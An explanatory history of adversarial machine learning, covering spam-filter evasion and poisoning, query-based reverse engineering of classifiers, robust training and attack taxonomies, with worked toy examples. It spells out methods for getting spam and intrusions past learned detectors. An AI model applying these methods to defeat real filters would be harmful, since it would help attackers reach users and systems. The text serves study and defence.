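# Adversarial machine learning as a research tradition: the security strand from 2004 and the deep-learning strand from 2014

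## What it means to attack a learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learning systems fail when someone chooses their inputs, or the data they learn from, to make them fail. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, counted more than 11,354 references in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Much of this literature concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, or malicious and harmless software.

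### Scores, thresholds and the same-distribution assumption

Many classifiers compute a score from the input and compare it with a threshold. Biggio (2025) describes a spam filter small enough to work by hand in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture on twenty years of the field. The filter assigns a weight of +2 to "start", +1 each to "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 to "university" and −4 to "campus". It adds the weights of the listed words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above zero. A stock tip that promises to start 2007 with a bang, with the portfolio's first winner of the year, contains all five positive words and scores +6.

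In practice a learning algorithm finds the weights from examples that already carry the right label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, write the classifier as a function h(x). Here x is a list of numbers called features (for the spam filter, a 1 for each listed word that is present and a 0 for each that is absent). A loss function l measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label y, and training looks for the function that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

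(1/n) Σ l(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The designer wants a low loss on mail that has not arrived yet. The average loss on old mail is a good guide to this only if old and new mail come from the same source. Learning theory therefore assumes that every example, in training, testing or use, is drawn from one fixed but unknown probability distribution D. Given that assumption and enough examples, one can prove that the learned function will probably have an expected loss close to the best achievable. This is why the standard theory is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Testing on held-back labelled examples relies on the same assumption.

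A spammer has no reason to respect it. In Biggio's example, the spammer writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which takes 3 points off the score because neither string is on the list, and adds the word "campus", which takes off 4 more. The score drops from 6 to −1, so the message reaches the inbox, where a person can still read the stock tip.

Mail also changes for innocent reasons, since people write about different things in December and in June. Unlike the spammer's changes, these have no particular tendency to produce messages that the filter misclassifies. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary altering D, either during training or once the model is in use, so that the training data no longer match the data the model receives in use.

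They add that the PAC guarantee covers only the average loss. A filter that misjudges 2 in every 100 messages drawn from D is respectable, but it fails every time against an attacker who can find those 2 and send only them. A classifier could even have 100 percent accuracy and still misclassify many inputs to which D gives probability zero. Stock tips containing "st4rt" and "campus" presumably had a probability close to zero before spammers had a filter to beat.

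### The vocabulary of attack

The spammer's attack is called **evasion**. He changed an input at test time so that a trained model misclassified it, without altering the model's weights.

**Poisoning** changes the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A cruder filter might set each word's weight to the number of spam messages that contain it minus the number of legitimate ones. If "campus" occurs in four legitimate messages and no spam, its weight is −4. An attacker then sends six spam messages containing "campus", the user marks them as spam, and the filter retrains. The weight becomes 6 − 4 = +2, so the word now counts against genuine university messages that contain it, even though the attacker controlled only some of the training data.

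Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A **white-box** attacker has full knowledge of the model. Against Biggio's filter, he can read the list of weights and pick "campus". A **black-box** attacker can only query the model, or build a substitute from similar data and work on that. How much he learns from a query depends on what the model returns. If the filter returns scores, he can find the weight of "campus" with two messages. The misspelled stock tip scores +3 without the word and −1 with it, so the weight must be −4. If the filter returns only a verdict, he sees that the message is blocked without "campus" and let through with it, which shows only that the weight is negative.

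Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but NIST justifies studying the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. In the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures showed. Someone who attacks a malware detector has to know which kinds of change could affect it. For example, adding code that never runs achieves nothing if the detector watches what a program does when it runs. Authors also define the terms differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box when the adversary has *some* information about the model or its training data, whereas NIST reserves the term for full knowledge and calls all partial knowledge "gray-box".

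An attacker with white-box knowledge can do better than trial and error by computing the **gradient** of the score with respect to the input, which lists the rate at which the score rises as each feature increases. For the spam filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message. For other models, it depends on the input. Suppose the score is the product of two features. At the point (2, 5) the score is 10 and the gradient is (5, 2), so lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.5, while lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.2. At (4, 1) the gradient is (1, 4), so lowering the second feature reduces the score more. Because the gradient can change in this way, the attacker takes a small step, recomputes it and steps again. Both strands of the field arrived at this method. The attacker changes the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas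 training, which also commonly uses gradients, changes the weights and keeps the data fixed.

Finally, researchers need a way to measure the size of a change, and two measures are common. The **L2 distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The **L-infinity distance** is the largest change in any single feature. A change of (3, 4) has an L2 size of √(9 + 16) = 5 and an L-infinity size of 4.

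The gap between L-infinity and L2 distance widens with the number of features. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by one grey level is a change of size 1 in L-infinity and √784 = 28 in L2. Shifting only one pixel, by 28 levels, is a change of size 28 in both. The choice of distance therefore determines which changes count as small. L-infinity is useless for the spam filter because each feature is 0 or 1, so any two messages with different features are exactly 1 apart, whether they differ in one word or fifty.

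### Other adversaries

In 2014, the year from which people usually date the deep-learning strand, "adversarial" acquired a second and unrelated meaning in the same field. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a way to make a neural network produce realistic data, such as images of digits or faces. They train two networks together. A generator G turns random noise z into artificial samples. A discriminator D receives a sample x and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The discriminator trains to be right and the generator trains to make it wrong, which gives a game over one quantity:

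min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second is over generated ones. A discriminator that assigns 0.9 to real samples and 0.1 to generated ones makes the quantity about −0.21 (in natural logarithms). If both networks are flexible enough, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the real data's distribution and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything. The quantity is then −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

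A generative adversarial network involves no attack, since one designer runs both networks and wants the synthetic data the generator produces. These networks are easily confused with adversarial examples because Ian Goodfellow co-wrote early papers on both, and because both literatures pose problems in which one player minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes. "Adversarial training" means training a classifier on attacks generated against it, not training a generator.

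Learning theory has an older model of an adversary that is also relevant here. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the PAC model in 1984, extended it a year later to training data that contains arbitrary errors. Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, worked out how much of this error a learner can tolerate, and published the full version in 1993. In their model, each request for a training example returns an honest one with probability 1 − β and whatever an adversary chooses with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distributions and the internal state of the learning algorithm. The learner must still find a rule whose error on honest data is below a target ε.

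Their first theorem is that, under weak conditions on the kind of rule to be learned, this is possible only if

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For 90 percent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the adversary must control less than 1/11 of the examples, or about 9 percent. To see why, suppose two candidate rules disagree about two inputs, u and w. Under the first rule, u is a positive example and w is not, and honest positive examples are u one time in ten and otherwise v, an input that both rules label positive. Under the second rule, u and w swap roles. Suppose also that the adversary controls exactly 1/11 of the positive examples, and always supplies w if the first rule is true and u if the second is. In both cases the learner receives u and w with probability 1/11 each and v with probability 9/11. The adversary treats the negative examples in the same way. The two situations then produce identically distributed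 data, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many examples it collects or however long it computes, and a wrong guess has an error rate of 10 percent.

The limit is so tight because the errors are malicious. When the only errors are labels flipped at random, efficient algorithms can learn some classes of rule at error rates approaching one half. Theorists still distinguish between these kinds of noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) divides noise models into "benign" ones, where the noise process treats all examples alike, and "adversarial" ones, which it traces back to Valiant.

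Kearns and Li were not really security researchers. Their examples of sources of error are an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and failing hardware. They modeled errors as the work of an adversary to avoid assuming that errors have a convenient form, and a bound that holds for malicious errors also holds for accidental ones. Their result is still a theorem about what was later called poisoning. NIST lists the 1988 paper among the early known instances of evasion, but this seems to be a mistake, because the adversary tampers only with the training examples and Kearns and Li measure the learner's error on clean data.

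A real attack on inputs at test time came from biometrics. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) made artificial fingers out of gelatin, which is cheap and easy to buy. They formed the moulds either by pressing a live finger into the moulding material or by processing the image of a print left on a surface such as glass. The second method matters more for security because it does not need the owner's cooperation. The 11 fingerprint devices they tested, which used optical or capacitive sensors, accepted the artificial fingers at extremely high rates. They noted that makers of such devices usually did not say whether their products checked that a finger was alive.

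Biggio and Roli count this work as a forerunner, and in one respect it is, because the researchers worked out what an impostor would present to a deployed recognition system and built it. But the attack does not depend on learning. A good enough copy of the right fingerprint should fool a hand-written matching rule as easily as one fitted to data. In the spam example, by contrast, the spammer exploits the particular weights that training produced.

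### The two strands

Histories of work on attacks of that kind usually divide it into two strands. The security strand starts in 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters whose opponents adapt to them. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed in 2005. The typical targets were spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware detectors, which had opponents from the start, and researchers first asked whether a classifier can keep working once the people it is meant to catch change their behaviour. The deep-learning strand starts in 2014 with Christian Szegedy and colleagues, although Biggio and Roli dispute the habit of dating the whole field from that year. Its typical target is a network that recognises objects in photographs. This strand also began with a different question. In Biggio's account, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what deep networks had learned, and while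 trying to interpret the networks' decisions they found that changes too small for a person to see could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

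## Spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary

Spammers attacked learned filters before anyone had a theory of how to do it. Most of these filters were "Bayesian", meaning that they estimated from past mail how much more often each word occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, then combined the estimates to classify the whole message. Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. They were trying both, but his own filtering rate was still over 99.7 percent. He had argued in 2002 that the good words would have to be unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends, and that a spammer could not know these. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that companies selling other kinds of filter said that adding words worked,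 while those with Bayesian filters said that it did not.

### Trying words on real filters

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, reported two attacks on it at the MIT Spam Conference in early 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through.

Graham-Cumming's second attack used feedback from a "web bug", a remote image in each message that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. According to a BBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy, and trained an "evil" filter on the copies that got through. This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past one user's filter. He considered the attack impractical, and a user can stop it by turning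 off remote images. He called attacks without feedback passive and attacks with feedback active. He also called both kinds "Bayesian poisoning", although they would now be called evasion.

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether common English words would get spam past a filter more easily than words from a dictionary. They took a very short spam message advertising a spyware remover and added different numbers of words from each source, making 1,000 variants for each number. The filter CRM114 caught every variant. A second filter, SpamBayes, which can also return "unsure", marked only 16 of 1,000 variants as spam when 50 common words were added, and was unsure about the rest. With 100 common words, it passed 943 as legitimate. It took 400 dictionary words to get 858 variants through.

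Graham-Cumming reports the objection that the messages in this test had hardly any header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Tony Meyer repeated the experiment in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004), posted to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, and got 781 of 1,000 variants through with 100 common words. His starting message was easier to disguise, though, since SpamBayes gave it a spam score of only 0.93, against 1.0 in the original test. The weakness was probably real, but the number of words needed depends a lot on the set-up.

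### The cheapest change

These experiments show that certain attacks worked against certain filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked what the best attack is and how a filter should respond to it. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they did not account for drift that depends on the classifier.

Dalvi and colleagues set up a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones. Adversary gains when a malicious message gets through and loses something for every change he makes to it. He cannot alter legitimate messages. Both players know all the gains and losses, and Adversary knows the filter's weights.

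The filter is **naive Bayes**, which assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose that "free" has weight +2.6 (about 13 times as common in spam), "pills" +1.0, "meeting" −1.2, "attached" −1.1 and "regards" −0.6, and that the filter blocks any message whose weights add up to more than 0. A spammer wants to send a message containing "free" and "pills", which scores 3.6. He incurs a penalty of 1 for each word he adds and 2 for each word he disguises, because disguising a word makes the sales pitch harder to read.

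| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise "free" | 2.6 | 2 |
| Disguise "pills" | 1.0 | 2 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.2 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | 1.1 | 1 |
| Add "regards" | 0.6 | 1 |

He has to lower the score by at least 3.6. All three good words together cost 3 but lower it by only 2.9. Disguising both spam words is enough but costs 4. The cheapest way is to disguise "free" and add "meeting", which costs 3 and brings the score to −0.2. ("Attached" would do just as well as "meeting".)

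In general, let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 if he does not, let Wᵢ be the cost of the change and gᵢ the amount by which it lowers the score. The spammer's problem is then an integer program:

minimise Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ the message's score minus the threshold

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution by rounding the weights to a grid. They find the lowest-cost way to achieve each possible reduction using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on, reusing the earlier answers at each step. A fine enough grid brings the result as close to the optimum as one likes. The spammer then changes the message only if delivery is worth more to him than the lowest cost. At a cost of 3, he makes the change if delivery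 is worth 3.5 but not if it is worth 2.5.

### The filter's reply

The filter's designer can run this reasoning backwards. Suppose that a message arrives with "pills" and "meeting" in it. Its score is −0.2, and since the weights are logarithms, the odds that it is spam are e^−0.2, or about 0.8 to 1. An ordinary filter lets it through. But the designer knows that spam containing "free" and "pills" now arrives in exactly this form. If A(x) is what the spammer turns message x into, the probability of seeing x′ among spam is the total probability of all the originals that end up as x′:

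P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

Suppose spam with "free" and "pills" used to be ten times as common as spam with "pills" and "meeting". The sum is at least eleven times the old value, which raises the odds that the message is spam to about 9 to 1, so the filter should block it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. In the setting where blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as missing a spam, the standard filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add words, the standard filter missed all 481 and the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed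 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

The adversary-aware filter also blocked at most one legitimate message, whereas the standard filter blocked two, even though a more suspicious filter usually raises more false alarms. It blocked fewer because an optimal spammer almost never sends a blockable message unaltered. In the example, if all spammers play optimally, a message that still contains "free" and "pills" must have come from a legitimate sender, so the filter lets it through. A lazy spammer who sends the original text will therefore also reach the inbox. The comparison on Ling-Spam did not test this weakness, because the adversary-aware filter faced only spammers who played their best strategy.

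Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer attacking an updated filter each time. They trained each new filter on the altered messages, labelled by the current adversary-aware filter. Adversarial training of deep networks is a later, related method. In the version where spammers add words, the players' strategies never stabilised. Once many spam messages contain "meeting", the retrained filter stops treating it as a good word and spammers drop it. The next filter, trained on spam without the word, treats it as a good word again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

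### Attackers who do not know the weights

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected that a real spammer rarely knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker much less. He has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He may send test messages, for example to an account of his own behind the same filter, and sees only whether each one arrives. He also has an ideal message xᵃ that he would send if there were no filter, and the cost of sending x instead is

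a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The task is to find the cheapest message that gets through, or one that costs at most k times as much, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. Lowd and Meek call this **adversarial classifier reverse engineering**. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole filter, only enough of it to find one good message.

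How easily an attacker can evade a linear classifier at near-minimum cost depends on the type of feature. If features can take any value, the attacker can estimate every weight by changing one feature at a time until the verdict flips. Changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost then brings the attacker as close to the minimum cost as desired. With yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, even deciding whether a given word could ever change a verdict is NP-complete. But Lowd and Meek prove that if every change has the same cost, the attacker can still find a message whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

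Their method starts from the legitimate message and moves it towards the ideal one. In an example with the same five weights, now hidden from the spammer, every change counts as 1. The ideal message contains "free" and "pills", and the legitimate message contains "meeting", "attached" and "regards", so they differ by five changes. The spammer puts "free" back and the message still passes, with a score of −0.3 that he cannot see. Four changes remain, and undoing any one of them gets the message blocked. He then tries to replace two changes with one by restoring "pills", dropping "regards" and taking "free" out again. This message passes with three changes. He can now drop "attached" as well, which leaves "pills" and "meeting", two changes away from the ideal. No single change to the ideal message would have got it through, so this is the optimum.

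The factor of two comes from the replacement step. If some other evasion needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have to shift the classifier's score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The method would then have replaced those two changes with that one instead of stopping.

Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used **maximum entropy**, which fits all the weights together to predict the labels instead of counting each word separately. An attacker who could add or remove any of 23,000 English words needed a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The median attack used at most 17 percent more changes than the fewest possible, and the worst used 50 percent more. The median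 number of queries was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, falling to 25,000 and 10,000 when the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict (16 percent for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy).

A spammer does not want to send thousands of queries to deliver one message. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that a spammer could add to many different messages. Their passive attacker compared word frequencies in news articles and other public text with those in public spam, and picked the words that were most common in the public text relative to the spam. The simpler active attacker took a message that the filter only just blocked, added one dictionary word at a time and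 kept the words that got it through. The more thorough active attacker also compared these good words with each other to find the strongest. The table shows how many words each attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
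| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The passive attack is worrying because public text was a good enough guide to which words the filters treated as innocent. Graham had argued that a spammer could not know this for a particular user, but these were global filters trained on many people's mail. Random dictionary words, however, made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

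The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the strongest word lists got 87 percent of the previously blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and almost all of it past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on messages altered by the attack, both filters were about as accurate as they had been without an attack. But the experiment covered only one round, so the spammer did not get to query the new filter, and the oscillation that Dalvi and colleagues found suggests that old words could become useful again. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

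### Spreading the weight

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate in normal use, missing 31 percent fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter, but it was much easier to beat with queries. Lowd and Meek attribute this weakness to its large weights. Its strongest good word alone could provide 63 percent of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13 percent for the strongest good word in the naive Bayes filter.

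The five-word filter has the same problem with "free". Suppose its designer gives "free" and "pills" a weight of 1.8 each, and disguising a word again costs 2. The spammer's message still scores 3.6, but disguising "free" now leaves a score of 1.8. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.6, which still counts as spam, so he has to add "attached" too, for a total cost of 4. Disguising both spam words also costs 4. This is the lowest cost of any successful evasion, up from 3, although the total weight is the same.

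Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, turned this idea into a training method. They assume that an adversary will delete up to K features from each example, choosing the ones that hurt the classifier most, and look for the weights that do best in that worst case. Ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, penalises an example by

max(0, 1 − y w·x)

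where w·x is the score and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The penalty is zero if the score is on the right side by at least 1. Globerson and Roweis replace it with

max(0, 1 − y w·x + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct verdict. With K = 1, the message with "free" and "pills" keeps a score of 1.0 under the uneven weights and 1.8 under the even ones. The training problem is still a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently, although it has many more variables than the usual one.

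They tested the method on artificial data with 20 features, one of which was far more informative than the rest. As they deleted this feature from more of the test examples, the ordinary classifier's error rose while the robust one's stayed roughly constant. They also wanted to handle changes that no attacker causes, such as a camera pixel dying or a word like "hurricane" predicting spam one month and being useless the next. For spam, however, their model covers only half of the spammer's options, because deleting a feature is like disguising a word, and the model has no equivalent for adding one.

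Kolcz and Teo's *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009) pursued the same aim by reweighting features. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) explains that a feature's importance may change once an adversary starts to modify inputs, so a classifier should not over- or underemphasise features on the basis of the training data.

Making the weights more even can cause the filter to misclassify legitimate messages. A legitimate message with "pills" and "meeting" scored −0.2 under the old weights but scores +0.6 under the new ones, so the filter now blocks it. When Lowd and Meek retrained their maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected that reducing the weights further would make the filter less accurate when it was not under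 attack.

The benefit of spreading the weight also depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the two spam features were quantities like pixel brightness, and the attacker could lower each by at most 0.1. The score would fall by 0.1 × (2.6 + 1.0) = 0.36 with uneven weights and by 0.1 × (1.8 + 1.8) = 0.36 with even ones, so spreading the weight would not help. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* concludes more generally that the right penalty on a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of evasion the classifier has to withstand.

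### Equilibrium models

Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied one move by each player. A natural next step is to look for an equilibrium, such as a **Nash equilibrium**, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This concept suits games in which both players move at once. In a **Stackelberg game**, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing that move.

Dalvi and colleagues considered Nash equilibria and stated that one always exists if each change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and the computation is intractable in general. A vocabulary of just five words allows 32 possible messages and 2³², or over four billion, ways of dividing them into spam and legitimate mail. They also thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally, and standard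 game theory doesn't explain how to play against one who doesn't.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, used a Stackelberg game in which the adversary first transforms his data, and the defender then sees the result and picks the classification rule that minimizes the loss from errors. One of their examples is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day, which may mean that malware is using it to send spam. The malware's author reduces the number of emails until the alarm stops. The defender could respond by lowering the threshold, but at some point this would flag too many innocent computers. The attacker won't send many fewer emails either, because he would earn too little. Once both stop adjusting, the defender can judge whether the detector is still worth having.

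Such models are hard to apply because each player has to know what the other wants. In the word example, suppose a delivered message is worth 3.5 to the spammer. The designer should then use the even weights, because evasion would cost 4 and the spammer would not bother. If the message is worth 5, he evades either filter, and the even weights add false alarms for very little benefit. Nobody outside the spammer's business knows the true value, and it will differ between spammers. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reply that one can estimate the payoffs in some applications. In online lending, for example, an applicant's cost is partly the money he spends on improving his profile.

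Real attackers also make moves that a model of adding and disguising words would not predict. As Biggio and Roli recount, in 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where filters that read words could not find it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

Equilibrium models can still be useful for comparing defences. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues show in simulations that a feature that works well at first may be of little use once the adversary adapts, which matters if the feature is expensive to collect. The model can also be rerun with different costs. For example, a lender could estimate the effect of checking whether applicants own their homes, which would make lying about ownership more expensive. A rough estimate of the attacker's payoff may be enough for such comparisons. The evenly weighted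 spam filter deters any spammer for whom a delivered message is worth between 3 and 4, so its designer does not need to know the exact value within that range.

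## Classifying attacks: the security researchers' threat model

The attackers in these models all want to get something past a trained classifier. An attacker might instead tamper with the training data, or try to make a filter block legitimate mail. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, classified the possible attacks on learning systems by three properties in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), using an intrusion detector as their example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) revised the scheme, illustrated it with a spam filter and used it to sort the existing literature.

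### Three axes, eight kinds of attack

**Influence** describes which data the attacker can change. A *causative* attack changes the training data, and an *exploratory* attack does not. Biggio and Roli note that these are more commonly called poisoning and evasion.

**Security violation** describes the harm. An *integrity* violation lets harmful inputs through, as when spam reaches the inbox. An *availability* violation makes the system unusable, usually because it blocks legitimate inputs. (In 2006 the group had counted both kinds of error here, provided there were enough of them to make the system useless.)

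**Specificity** is how narrow the attacker's aim is, and it varies by degree. A *targeted* attack concerns one input or a few, while an *indiscriminate* attack concerns a broad class, such as any spam at all.

These properties can combine in any way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of attack. The table adapts the cases that Barreno and colleagues gave for a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail.

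| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to accept one planned spam message | Train it to accept at least one of many variants of the message |
| Causative, availability | Train it to block a particular legitimate message | Train it to block so much normal mail that the user turns it off |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise the words of one chosen spam message until it passes | Alter several spam campaigns and send whichever passes |
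| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox with replies to forged mail | Flood the inboxes of a whole organisation |

As an example of a causative integrity attack, suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will accept the sales pitch too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before he sends the pitch. It is also harder if the pitch needs a word like "Viagra", which the filter already treats as a strong sign of spam.

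In the example of an exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large mailing. The victim then receives all the bounce messages, holiday replies and complaints, and can no longer find his real mail among them. The example is odd because the filter correctly lets the replies through, since they are not spam.

When Barreno and colleagues sorted the literature, the only work they could put in the same cell was on ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which do not involve learning. They suspected that an attacker who cannot influence a system's training has easier ways to disrupt the system than through its classifier. The cell contains only a dash in the corresponding table in Biggio and Roli's survey.

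The other cells of the taxonomy contained more prior work. Kearns and Li's theorem covers all four causative kinds of attack, since their adversary can change his share of the examples in any way. The word-adding attacks on spam filters are exploratory integrity attacks. So are some earlier attacks on intrusion detectors, from 2002, two years before histories usually start the security strand. One such detector learns which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) occur in normal use. Tan and colleagues rewrote two known exploits so that every sequence short enough for the detector to check also occurred in normal use.

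Barreno's group also used the scheme to look for kinds of attack that had received little attention, as he describes in his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008). This led them to causative availability attacks, and they built two that make the spam filter SpamBayes block legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues also used the three axes to define a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the data that the classifier will face and, if the attack is causative, another for tampering with the training data. Influence determines which moves the attacker has, while violation and specificity determine which errors count. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the defender loses heavily only if one particular message gets through. The attacker moves last, because the attacker's procedure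 may depend on the trained classifier, whereas in the game of Dalvi and colleagues the adversary-aware filter moved last.

### The price of one attack

The 2006 paper includes one case in which the attacker's effort can be calculated. A detector treats an event as normal if it lies within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data. It regularly retrains, adding every new event it judged normal. The attacker wants it to accept an intrusion outside this sphere, so he keeps submitting events on the edge of the sphere nearest to the intrusion. As the detector retrains, the centre of the sphere moves towards the intrusion.

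If the detector starts with 100 events, the attacker's first event moves the centre by R/101, his next by R/102, and so on. The steps shrink as the data accumulate. To move the centre by D radii from a start of N events, he needs at least

N(e^D − 1)

events of his own. With N = 100, that is 172 events for one radius, 639 for two and 1,909 for three. Barreno and colleagues chose this detector because it is simple enough to analyse, and they assume that every new event comes from the attacker. Honest events would pull the centre back, so a real attacker would probably need more.

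### Naming the field

Huang, Joseph and colleagues gave the field its name in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) and defined it as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". The paper grew out of a talk that Doug Tygar, one of the Berkeley group, had given the year before. The name had appeared by 2007, when the abstract for *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, a workshop at the leading machine learning conference NIPS, referred to "adversarial machine learning problems".

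Huang and colleagues added a third kind of violation, **privacy**, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as details about the people whose data trained it. They also described the attacker's abilities in more detail than the three axes allow.

Their *insertion* model gives the attacker complete control over a small number of data points. This suits spam, because a spammer can write whatever he likes but can get only a limited number of messages into the training set. In the *alteration* model, the attacker can change every data point, but only to a limited degree. This suits a monitor that records the volume of network traffic in each period. The attacker can add some traffic of his own, but he cannot create an extra period, and other people's traffic contributes to every measurement.

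The application also determines which attacks make sense. Users of a personal spam filter have no reason to mislabel their own mail, and an attacker would find it hard to trick them into marking spam as legitimate. The attacker can more easily send them scrambled messages that advertise nothing but that they will still mark as spam. Huang and colleagues therefore considered it unrealistic to use mislabelled spam for integrity attacks on SpamBayes, and studied availability attacks instead. The network monitor they studied uses no labels, so both kinds of attack could work against it.

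The security researchers based their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge on Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which was true for SpamBayes because its source code was public. But they warned against assuming that the attacker knows everything. An attacker who has the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, and a defender who plans only for such an attacker may be too pessimistic.

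### Goal, knowledge and capability

Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and their colleagues at the University of Cagliari wanted a version of the scheme that a designer could use to test a particular system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, describe an attacker by three things:

- His goal combines a violation with a specificity, for example to get as much spam as possible past the filter.
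- His knowledge may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights and any feedback from the classifier.
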